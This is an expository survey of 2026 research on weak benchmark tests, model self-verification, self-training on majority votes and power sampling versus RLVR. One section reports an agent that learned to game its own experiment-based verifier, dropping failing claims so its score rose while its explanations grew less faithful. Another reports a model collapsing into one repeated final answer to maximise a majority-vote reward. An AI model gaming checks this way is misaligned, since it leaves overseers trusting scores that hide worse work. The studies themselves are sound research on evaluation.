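Recent audits show that weak tests still accept many wrong programs from much stronger models. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran, then created plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. The top 30 systems on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (about 20 percent), and the leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. An earlier audit, *UTBoost* (2025), found insufficient tests for only 26 of the 500 problems.

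The stronger tests had errors too. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 problems required details specific to the human-written patch, and they corrected these tests before calculating the results. Excluding those problems instead would lower the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15 percent.

The link between weak models and false positives is much less clear in these results. Yu and colleagues report scores for 29 models that all used a simple command-line scaffold. The ten highest-scoring models lost an average of 25 percent of their passes under the new tests, and the ten lowest-scoring lost 27 percent.

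| Model | Original tests | Stronger tests | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 9.0% | 6.6% | 27% |

This is compatible with the estimate by Stroebl and colleagues, which assumes unlimited attempts at every problem. These scores count one patch per problem, so a weak model's few passes are probably mostly on easy problems, where its patches are more likely to be right. Resampling would add passes on harder problems, where more of the passing patches would be wrong.

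*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the original tests on 85.0 percent of the same 500 problems. Language-model auditors then searched for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the human-written ones. Its patches passed this check on only 58.2 percent of the problems, so about 32 percent of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the audit. That probably overstates how many were wrong, because the audit treats the human patch as correct on every input, even where the problem description may allow more than one behavior.

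Human reviewers are stricter still. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written patches that the projects had accepted. Some of these rejections were for poor code quality, so the result does not estimate how often the tests accept wrong patches.

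SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1 percent of the problems according to OpenAI's AI-assisted review, and in 9.4 percent according to human engineers. Yu and colleagues found weak tests far more often. On 97 of 150 sampled problems, their stronger tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. The two results are compatible because a test can miss an unusual mistake without making the problem unusable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired some of the flawed problems and discarded others, leaving 642.

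A coding agent working on a new bug often has to write its own tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how this would change their results. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines such tests using 82,579 candidate patches for 619 problems. It points out that a test suite can fail on the buggy program and pass on the correct patch, as it should, yet still accept wrong patches or reject other correct ones.

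## Models that check their own answers

A coding agent that writes its own tests uses the same weights to produce an answer and to help judge it. For a mathematics problem, a program can likewise sample several solutions, show each one to the model in a new conversation, ask whether it is correct, and return one that the model accepts. Researchers call this self-verification.

Self-verification seems to answer the objection that part of a pass@k score should be credited to the verifier. If the same weights generate and check the answers, any knowledge used in checking was already in the weights. On the 3-in-1,000 problem, selection has to add 8.4 bits, which the weights would now also supply, in a second pass.

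The weights don't run this procedure themselves, though. A control program decides how many solutions to draw, passes them back and acts on the verdicts. The checks also take extra computation. Sometimes the program even extracts a verdict that the model never writes. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), it asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probabilities of the next token. It then adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" and of "False" and calculates

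confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

A model might give "True" a probability of 0.99 for one answer and 0.90 for another. The program can use that difference, but someone who reads only the model's replies would rarely see it, because the model would almost always write "True" for both.

The checking prompt also comes from outside the model. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prints the one it uses for mathematics. The prompt lists mistakes to look for, such as bad arithmetic and misused theorems. It also tells the model to accept an incomplete proof if the answer and the calculations are right, and to accept when a suspected error is ambiguous. People chose these rules, which affect how many wrong answers are accepted. But the rules contain nothing about the specific problem, so they are closer to a proof checker's rules of logic than to an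 answer key.

The argument therefore holds for knowledge of the problem but not for the procedure. It also depends on whether models can distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones, which experiments can test.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of how much checking helps. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that verifies them, and J(f) the average accuracy of a single answer from f. Reweighting multiplies f's probability for each answer by a weight based on g's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The generation–verification gap is

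gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. A generator that is already 99 percent accurate can gain only 1 point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible:

relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If 40 out of 100 answers to a problem are correct, it accepts 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the accepted answers are correct.

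| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problem | 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| Easier problem | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 50% |

The generation–verification gap is the improvement in performance from using a verifier rather than taking a single sample. The selection gap is how far a selection method still falls short of an oracle verifier.

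More generally, if a model solves a problem with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b, but it can be tiny when p is small. On the 3-in-1,000 problem, the verifier in the example would raise accuracy only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. A model can therefore be useful for checking its own work and still fail to find the rare successes that put base models ahead at large k.

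### How much models gain by checking themselves

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mainly on GSM8K and MATH, and had a model check each answer once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, the model compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

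With nearly every method, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems. One exception was a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which gained 3.4 points in one comparison when the score was the probability of "Correct". Medium and large models always gained a little when they reasoned before judging. In the same comparison, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

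When models scored answers after written reasoning, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, perhaps because the generator and verifier improve together in self-verification and their effects on the gap partly cancel. In experiments that paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap for a given generator, but a stronger generator narrowed it for a given verifier because its mistakes were harder to detect.

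Song and colleagues still relied partly on an answer key, because they reported results at the acceptance thresholds that worked best, and finding those thresholds requires problems with known answers. The best thresholds were similar across models, but the researchers don't expect them to carry over to other tasks.

Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these rounds raised pass@k at small k and lowered it at large k. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with RLVR, so the pattern can occur with or without an outside verifier. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers and settles on wrong ones instead.

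### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer is easier than finding it when a correct answer has properties one can test without knowing how to produce it. Checking a completed 4-by-4 sudoku only requires looking at its four rows, four columns and four boxes. Solving the puzzle takes a search, and no known method solves every puzzle quickly as the grid grows.

A language model still has to check its answers correctly. Song and colleagues gave models 288 sudoku puzzles of this size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8 percent in one attempt and 25.8 percent after filtering its own answers, but versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained less than 0.1 percentage points. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku.

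A trivia answer has no internal structure to test, and a model that doesn't know who won a match can't work it out from a team's name. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, self-verification improved every model by less than 1 point, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent correctly.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a large gap on factual questions with a different test. Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues gave models a correct or incorrect answer and asked whether it was true. A model may recognize a fact that it never produces, in which case filtering its own answers can't help. Davidson and colleagues distinguish such factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, where a model prefers better writing than it can produce.

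Researchers trained eight open models, from four families, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When new training text changed an answer without saying that the old one was false, the models stated the new answer but accepted both as correct.

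Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50 percent of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. This could help when two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it will accept only the correct score 70 percent of the time and only the wrong one 2.4 percent of the time. The 70 percent isn't directly comparable to the 50 percent, because the people have already narrowed the answer to two candidates. If a coin toss decides the cases where GPT 5.4 accepts or rejects both scores, the result is right 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss alone.

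Some claims are hard even for experts to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to judge claims in research reports written by AI agents. Without assistance, the specialists were right only 60.8 percent of the time.

Solving problems and checking answers are partly separate skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to generate answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them. However, training it only to check its own answers improved its problem-solving about as much as training it to solve problems. A pass@k score measures only generation, so it can miss the model's ability to check answers, which also affects how useful the model is.

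### Errors that the generator and checker share

A model that uses a false rule to solve a problem will probably use it again when checking the answer. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, 20 percent contain careless slips and 20 percent follow from a false rule. On each check, the model has a 90 percent chance of accepting an answer that is correct or based on the false rule, and a 10 percent chance of accepting one with a slip. After one check, 73 percent of the accepted answers are correct. A majority vote over very many independent checks would remove the slips but keep the answers based on the false rule, so the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise only to 75 percent.

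*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a workflow for economic theory in which one AI system proposes claims and another tries to refute them. Its author acknowledges that neither system would catch a flawed lemma they shared, and that failing to refute a claim doesn't prove it.

Checking answers with a different company's model helps, but it doesn't make the errors independent. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on past values of the S&P 500 stock index. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but both were wrong on the same question more than twice as often as expected by chance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* separates self-verification, verification by models of the same family, and verification by models of other families, which is sensible because errors can overlap.

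Shared errors do more damage when a model trains on its own verdicts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. On two training sets, the model's best scores matched those from training on the true answers. On a third, harder set, test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward because every answer matches the most common one. Stopping training early can avoid the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

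*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains why such training works at first. Suppose the most common answer, which is used as the label, is wrong and appears in 30 percent of the samples, while the other 70 percent are other wrong answers. Those 70 percent correctly receive no reward, so most of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. As training makes the answers more uniform, the most common wrong answer may grow to 95 percent of the samples, leaving only 5 percent of the rewards right. In the paper's run with a small Qwen3 model, the overall share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent.

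To fix this, they train the same model as a verifier, using the majority answer as a correct example and the rarest answer as a wrong one. They then remove problems where the verifier rejects most of the solutions that reached the majority answer. This kept more than 90 percent of the rewards correct, and final accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher on average than with majority voting alone.

Pan and colleagues also measured how often models judged their own answers correctly. The table compares this with the score a model would get by accepting every answer, which equals its accuracy on the problems. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the base models in the main comparison by Yue and colleagues.

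| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: correct verdicts | 54.0% | 12.9% |
| Before training: score for accepting everything | 50.1% | 5.2% |
| After training: correct verdicts | 86.5% | 58.8% |
| After training: score for accepting everything | 76.8% | 14.6% |

Before training, the model was only slightly better at checking answers than a verifier that accepts everything. Training helped greatly, but the trained verifier still scored only 58.8 percent on AIME24, where rejecting every answer would have scored about 85 percent.

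### A separate model as verifier

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, compared having a model check its own answers with having a separate model check them. In their procedure, a prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and the prover may revise its answer in response. If the verifier is good, the answers it accepts without revision should be much more accurate than the rest.

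The prover in the table is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the questions are from GPQA-Diamond. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a smaller model.

| Verifier | Accepted without revision | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet itself | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Haiku | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Haiku, required to challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |

Haiku, the weaker model, separated Sonnet's correct answers from its wrong ones better than Sonnet did, with a difference of 29 to 32 points compared with about 14. But Sonnet produced and checked its answers within a single response, while Haiku checked them in a separate conversation and saw only the case Sonnet stated for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Haiku did better because of its different weights or because of the fresh conversation. Giving Sonnet's answers to a second copy of Sonnet would test this.

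Haiku also caught errors that repeated sampling missed. On 12 questions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples, and the stricter version of the procedure withheld approval on 8 of them. But sampling was the better filter overall. All eight samples agreed on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were right.

A verifier that lacks the necessary knowledge can be worse than none. When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the answers it accepted were right 15.2 percent of the time, about 7 percentage points less often than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it could not assess. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the accepted answers were right 59 percent of the time and the rest 31 percent.

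### Finding errors in research papers

Verifiers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark for detecting errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Its main measure is recall, the share of known errors that a verifier finds. The first reasoning models, eighteen months before the study, had a recall of about 30 percent. By February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest cost of reaching 50 percent recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

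The 99 percent applies to papers with a single known error. If a paper had ten errors and the verifier found each with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would find all ten about 90 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper has more than one error. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use for choosing which papers a person should check.

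A model can achieve high recall by reporting errors everywhere, so precision, the share of reported errors that are real, also matters. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the findings of an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. They did not measure the precision of Codex 5.6 Sol, which had 99 percent recall, so their results don't show how many false alarms it raises.

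*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist that an AI verifier checked 1,000 economics papers written by AI and found errors in all of them, including at least one severe error in 842. If the verifier often reports errors that aren't there, both figures are too high. The same report describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda on papers in economic theory, in which AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace human judgment in finding one.

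### Verifiers that an agent can learn to satisfy

A verifier that works well on ordinary answers may stop working when a model chooses its answers to pass it. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this with an agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. The verifier runs experiments instead of asking the model for a verdict. If the agent claims a piece of input data is important, for example, the verifier removes that data, retrains the system and measures how much accuracy drops. The score is the average drop across the agent's claims.

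An average like this is easy to manipulate. If the agent makes eight claims, and contradicting two of them lowers accuracy by 0.04 each while contradicting the other six has no effect, the score is 0.01. If the agent stated only those two claims, the score would rise to 0.04 without any change to the system.

Lee and colleagues first checked whether the verifier had enough influence to be worth gaming. They divided its average contribution to the agent's objective by the standard deviation of the task accuracy. In their original setup the ratio was below 0.09, so the absence of gaming there was no evidence that the verifier was robust. When they increased its influence until the ratio was far above 1, the agent still didn't shorten its lists of claims, although it did so when instructed. But the runs were short and the feedback didn't include the number of claims, so the agent had little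 chance to discover this way of gaming the verifier.

The agent exploited the verifier when it could test claims before submitting them. On four of six tasks, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. But its explanations became less faithful on new data, and the scores visible during the run did not show this. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one language model with three runs per condition, and the way the verifier scores small systems may explain part of the decline. It still shows that the control program matters even when an agent has its own verifier, since the program determines whether the agent can consult the verifier before committing to an answer.

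### Finding rare correct answers without a key

Better model verifiers weaken the objection that users have no substitute for an answer key, but how much they help depends on how rare correct answers are. The table shows how accurate the accepted answers would be if verifiers never rejected a correct solution and rejected wrong ones as often as CRED's verifiers found errors.

| Wrong answers rejected | Model right 0.3% of the time | Model right 10% of the time |
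|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Five in six | 1.8% | 40% |
| 99% | 23% | 92% |

These figures are illustrative, because CRED tests economics papers, not solutions to hard mathematics problems. They suggest that a current verifier could recover most of the correct answers when a model is right one time in ten, but that most of the answers it accepted would still be wrong when the model is right 3 times in 1,000.

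Success with a strong verifier also doesn't show that the generator deserves the credit. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was barely better at judging its own answers than a verifier that accepts everything, so it could not have found its own rare successes on AIME24. A user would need a much stronger model to find them, and that model might be able to solve the problems itself. Comparing the pair against the stronger model alone, with the same total compute, would show whether the base model's samples add anything.

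## Better sampling without a verifier

A verifier works on answers the model has already produced. Another approach is to change how the sampler draws answers, so that a single answer is more likely to be right. This approach can test the disputed cases. If a sampler with no information about which answers are correct raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.3 percent to 50 percent, the success did not depend on a verifier.

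The sampler's settings can carry a little information about correctness if people tuned them on problems with known answers. But choosing one of 16 settings adds at most 4 bits for a whole benchmark, while selecting a correct answer to the 3-in-1,000 problem takes 8.4 bits for that problem alone. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, since a better sampler might still succeed.

### Power sampling

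Power sampling draws whole answers in proportion to the model's probability for them, raised to a power α above 1:

q(x) = p(x)^α / (sum of p(x′)^α over all possible answers x′)

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This helps if the more probable answers are also more often correct.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but on one token at a time. A temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods give different results. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each a or b, with p(ab) = 0.44, p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.28 and p(aa) = 0. At power 2, the answers that start with a have total weight 0.44² = 0.1936, and those that start with b have 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.1568, so power sampling favors a as the first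 token. A temperature of 1/2 favors b, because it squares the total probability of each first token, which gives 0.44² = 0.1936 for a and 0.56² = 0.3136 for b.

| Answer | Base model | Power 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 55% | 38% |
| ba | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| bb | 28% | 22% | 31% |

Lowering the temperature has made the most probable answer less likely. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove that power sampling multiplies each next token's low-temperature weight by a look-ahead factor, the sum of p^α over all the ways the answer could continue. After a, the only continuation is b, with probability 1, so the factor is 1. After b, there are two continuations with probability 0.5 each, so the factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and b's weight falls from 0.3136 to 0.1568. Low-temperature sampling leaves this factor out, so it can favor a token that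 leads to many individually improbable answers.

### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

The sum in the formula for q(x) covers every possible answer, so no program can calculate it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities, in which the sum cancels. Karan and Du use the algorithm as follows, with α = 4.

1. The program extends the answer by a block of up to 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at temperature 1/4.
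2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. It keeps the text before that position and has the model rewrite the rest, up to the end of the block.
4. It calculates an acceptance probability for replacing the old text x with the new text x′:

   A = min{1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] × [r(x | x′) / r(x′ | x)]}

Here r(x′ | x) is the probability that a rewrite of x produces x′.
5. It switches to the new text with probability A and otherwise keeps the old text.
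6. After ten rewrites it adds the next block, and it continues until the answer is complete.

The first ratio in A favors the more probable text. The second corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. In the two-token example, suppose α = 2 and the model rewrites from the first token at its ordinary probabilities. For a move from ba to ab, the product of the ratios is (0.1936/0.0784) × (0.28/0.44) = 1.57, so the program always accepts it. For the reverse move, the product is 0.64, so the program accepts it 64 percent of the time. After many rewrites, ab appears 55 percent of the time, which matches the formula.

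Like a verifier, the algorithm accepts and rejects candidates, but it does so using only the base model's probabilities, without checking whether the answers are correct.

### Results against RLVR

Karan and Du compared power sampling with RLVR training, which used GRPO on mathematics problems from MATH. Each score in the table is the percentage of problems a method solved with a single final answer.

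| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
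| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling closed 87 percent of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 86 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of RLVR's gain in single-attempt scores on these problems was therefore available from the base weights without a verifier. Power sampling also kept the answers varied. When many samples were drawn from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, pass@k with power sampling matched the base model's, while GRPO's fell behind.

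Most of the gain on MATH500 came from lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 25-point gain. Ordinary sampling is therefore a weak baseline. The results for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct provide little evidence about RLVR, because GRPO barely changed the model's mathematics score and lowered its score on the HumanEval programming problems. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so it isn't a base model in the usual sense.

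Power sampling also generates many more tokens than ordinary sampling, 8.84 times as many on MATH500 by Karan and Du's estimate. A user could instead use those tokens for a majority vote among about nine ordinary answers. Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by estimating the look-ahead factor from short trial continuations of the most likely next tokens, and report that this is more than ten times faster.

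### When probable answers are better answers

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the condition under which raising the power helps. Let P be the probability that power sampling returns a correct answer to a given problem. Let δ be the average log-probability of its correct answers minus that of its wrong ones. Then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

A higher power increases the share of answers with above-average log-probability, so the share of correct answers rises only if δ is positive and falls if δ is negative.

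In a simplified version of the 3-in-1,000 problem, suppose each correct answer is r times as probable as each wrong one. Power sampling then multiplies the odds of success by r^(α−1). With α = 4 and r = 7, the success rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 51 percent. Such a large increase is possible when the model has a few fairly probable correct solutions and very many improbable wrong ones. If each correct answer is instead half as probable as each wrong one, the same α lowers the success rate to 0.04 percent. A pass@k score can't distinguish these cases, because p is the same in both before power sampling.

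Xiao and colleagues tested five powers from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. One problem needed a power of 16 for its best accuracy, while another was already at 100 percent with a power of 2. At the usual power of 4, accuracy averaged 17 percentage points below what each problem's best power gave. They then built a sampler that sets the power for each problem based on whether the more probable answers agree with each other. It scored 81.4 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, above GRPO's 78.5 percent. But the sampler takes a majority vote over its samples, so this is not a comparison of single answers.

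### What the samplers do in practice

Metropolis–Hastings reaches the power distribution only after enough rewrites, and long texts can require an enormous number. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical samplers don't reach this distribution. Even with 400 rewrites, the algorithm tended to get stuck on a high-probability answer as α increased, and it behaved like a search that accepts only changes that raise the probability.

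A faster method, sequential Monte Carlo, grows many partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces those with low weight with copies of those with high weight. In one run with 64 partial answers, only about 8 answers still had significant weight within 64 tokens. By the end, all the answers descended from six beginnings.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler rule. Every 64 tokens, the program keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial answers and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1 percent, sequential Monte Carlo 70.6 percent and the simple rule 70.0 percent. The rule also recovered most or all of the extra gain on MATH500 for two instruction-tuned models, but on GPQA-Diamond it did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models. Generating complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per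 token worked slightly better there, with gains of at most about 1.5 points.

The samplers miss their target, but this matters little for the question of credit. Choosing probable answers uses no information about correctness beyond the model's own probabilities, so the simple rule passes the test wherever it works. Those probabilities are useful but, as Chen and colleagues showed with Codex, they don't replace a good verifier.

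Reaching the target could even be harmful, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities and usually shrinks as the answer gets longer. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.107, while a 300-token solution with 0.99 per token has only 0.049. Raising both totals to the fourth power favors the short answer by 23 to 1. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution more closely, its answers became very short and useless.

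### Damage to majority voting

Someone without an answer key may want to sample several answers and choose one by vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power weighting can make the result of the vote worse even when it increases the total probability of correct answers.

Suppose three different correct solutions each have probability 0.15, one wrong solution has probability 0.30, and the rest is spread thinly over other answers. Voting favors the correct answer by 45 to 30 percent because it counts together all solutions that reach the same answer. Power weighting favors the single most probable solution, which here is wrong. At power 4, the three correct solutions have a combined weight of 3 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.0015, and the wrong solution has a weight of 0.30⁴ = 0.0081, more than five times as much.

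Yang and colleagues drew eight answers per problem from three models on three benchmarks and weighted them as power sampling would at α = 4. In seven of the nine cases, the weighted answers scored lower than an unweighted vote or, for code, a comparable consensus method. The largest drop was from 34.1 to 15.7 percent, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics. In that case, weighting did worse than taking a single unweighted sample, which scored 21.5 percent. Reweighting eight ordinary samples only approximates drawing new ones from the power distribution, but the results show that probability can be a poor guide to correctness for some models.

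### Harder problems

MATH500 is fairly easy for current base models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on the AIME, a harder competition that much of the argument about base models relies on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated problems from AIME 2022 or 2023. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00 to 19.32 percent on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

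Power sampling showed no consistent gain on these problems. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.75 percent, compared with 9.58 percent for standard sampling at temperature 0.6, but always taking the most probable token scored 13.33 percent. On AIME 2022–2024, power and standard sampling both scored 10.00 percent. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than standard sampling on both AIME 2024 and 2025. It also made long answers less reliable. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

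On MATH-500, power sampling improved results by only 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, or 18 to 27 percent of the gain from RLVR. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline, standard sampling, already used a lower temperature.

Power sampling also didn't uncover many rare successes. With eight samples per problem from the 4-billion-parameter model, it solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems at least once, while standard sampling solved 408. Standard sampling missed only two of those 400. Power sampling's pass@1 was higher mainly because it more reliably solved problems the base model already solved. This supports the claim that the base weights could already produce many ordinary successes, but gives little support to the same claim about successes that appear once in hundreds of attempts.

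### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues next asked which of the trained model's tokens produce its gain. Their program runs the base and trained models side by side on the same text. If both models have the same most probable next token, the program samples from the base model. If not, it inserts the trained model's most probable token.

Taking about 4 percent of the tokens from the trained model raised AIME pass@1 to 18.44 percent. The increase recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 109 percent). On MATH-500, the method recovered the whole gain.

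The 4 percent share of tokens replaced is a poor measure of how much help the base model received, since each replacement also affects everything the base model writes afterward. Answers became almost twice as long as the base model's own. In an average answer of 6,217 tokens, 4 percent is about 250 tokens. If the base model gave each of these a probability of 0.25, the trained model would add 2 bits per token, or 500 bits per answer, compared with 8.4 bits for selecting the right answer to the 3-in-1,000 problem. Many of those bits may be unimportant, since about three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

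The choice of token affected the score. In one comparison, every answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. At later points where the two models disagreed, the program used either the base model's most probable token, which gave 14.74 percent, or the trained model's, which gave 18.44 percent. Imitating the trained model's style with fixed rules lowered the base model's score. The trained model often writes "Wait" before rechecking a step, but forcing the base model to write it after certain formulas cut pass@1 from 10.00 to 4.48 percent.

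Token replacement also raised pass@256 to 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the lead over the base model just includes zero. So the trained model's choices can help on hard problems even when its own pass@k curve falls to the base model's level.

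None of this counts as success without a verifier, because the program consults the trained model at every step, and that model learned its choices from an answer key.

### Does an opening word belong to the sampler?

When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with "Alright" and then let it generate the rest, its AIME pass@1 rose from 10.00 to 13.23 percent, which is 35 percent of the gain from RLVR. Forcing "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.61 percent, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

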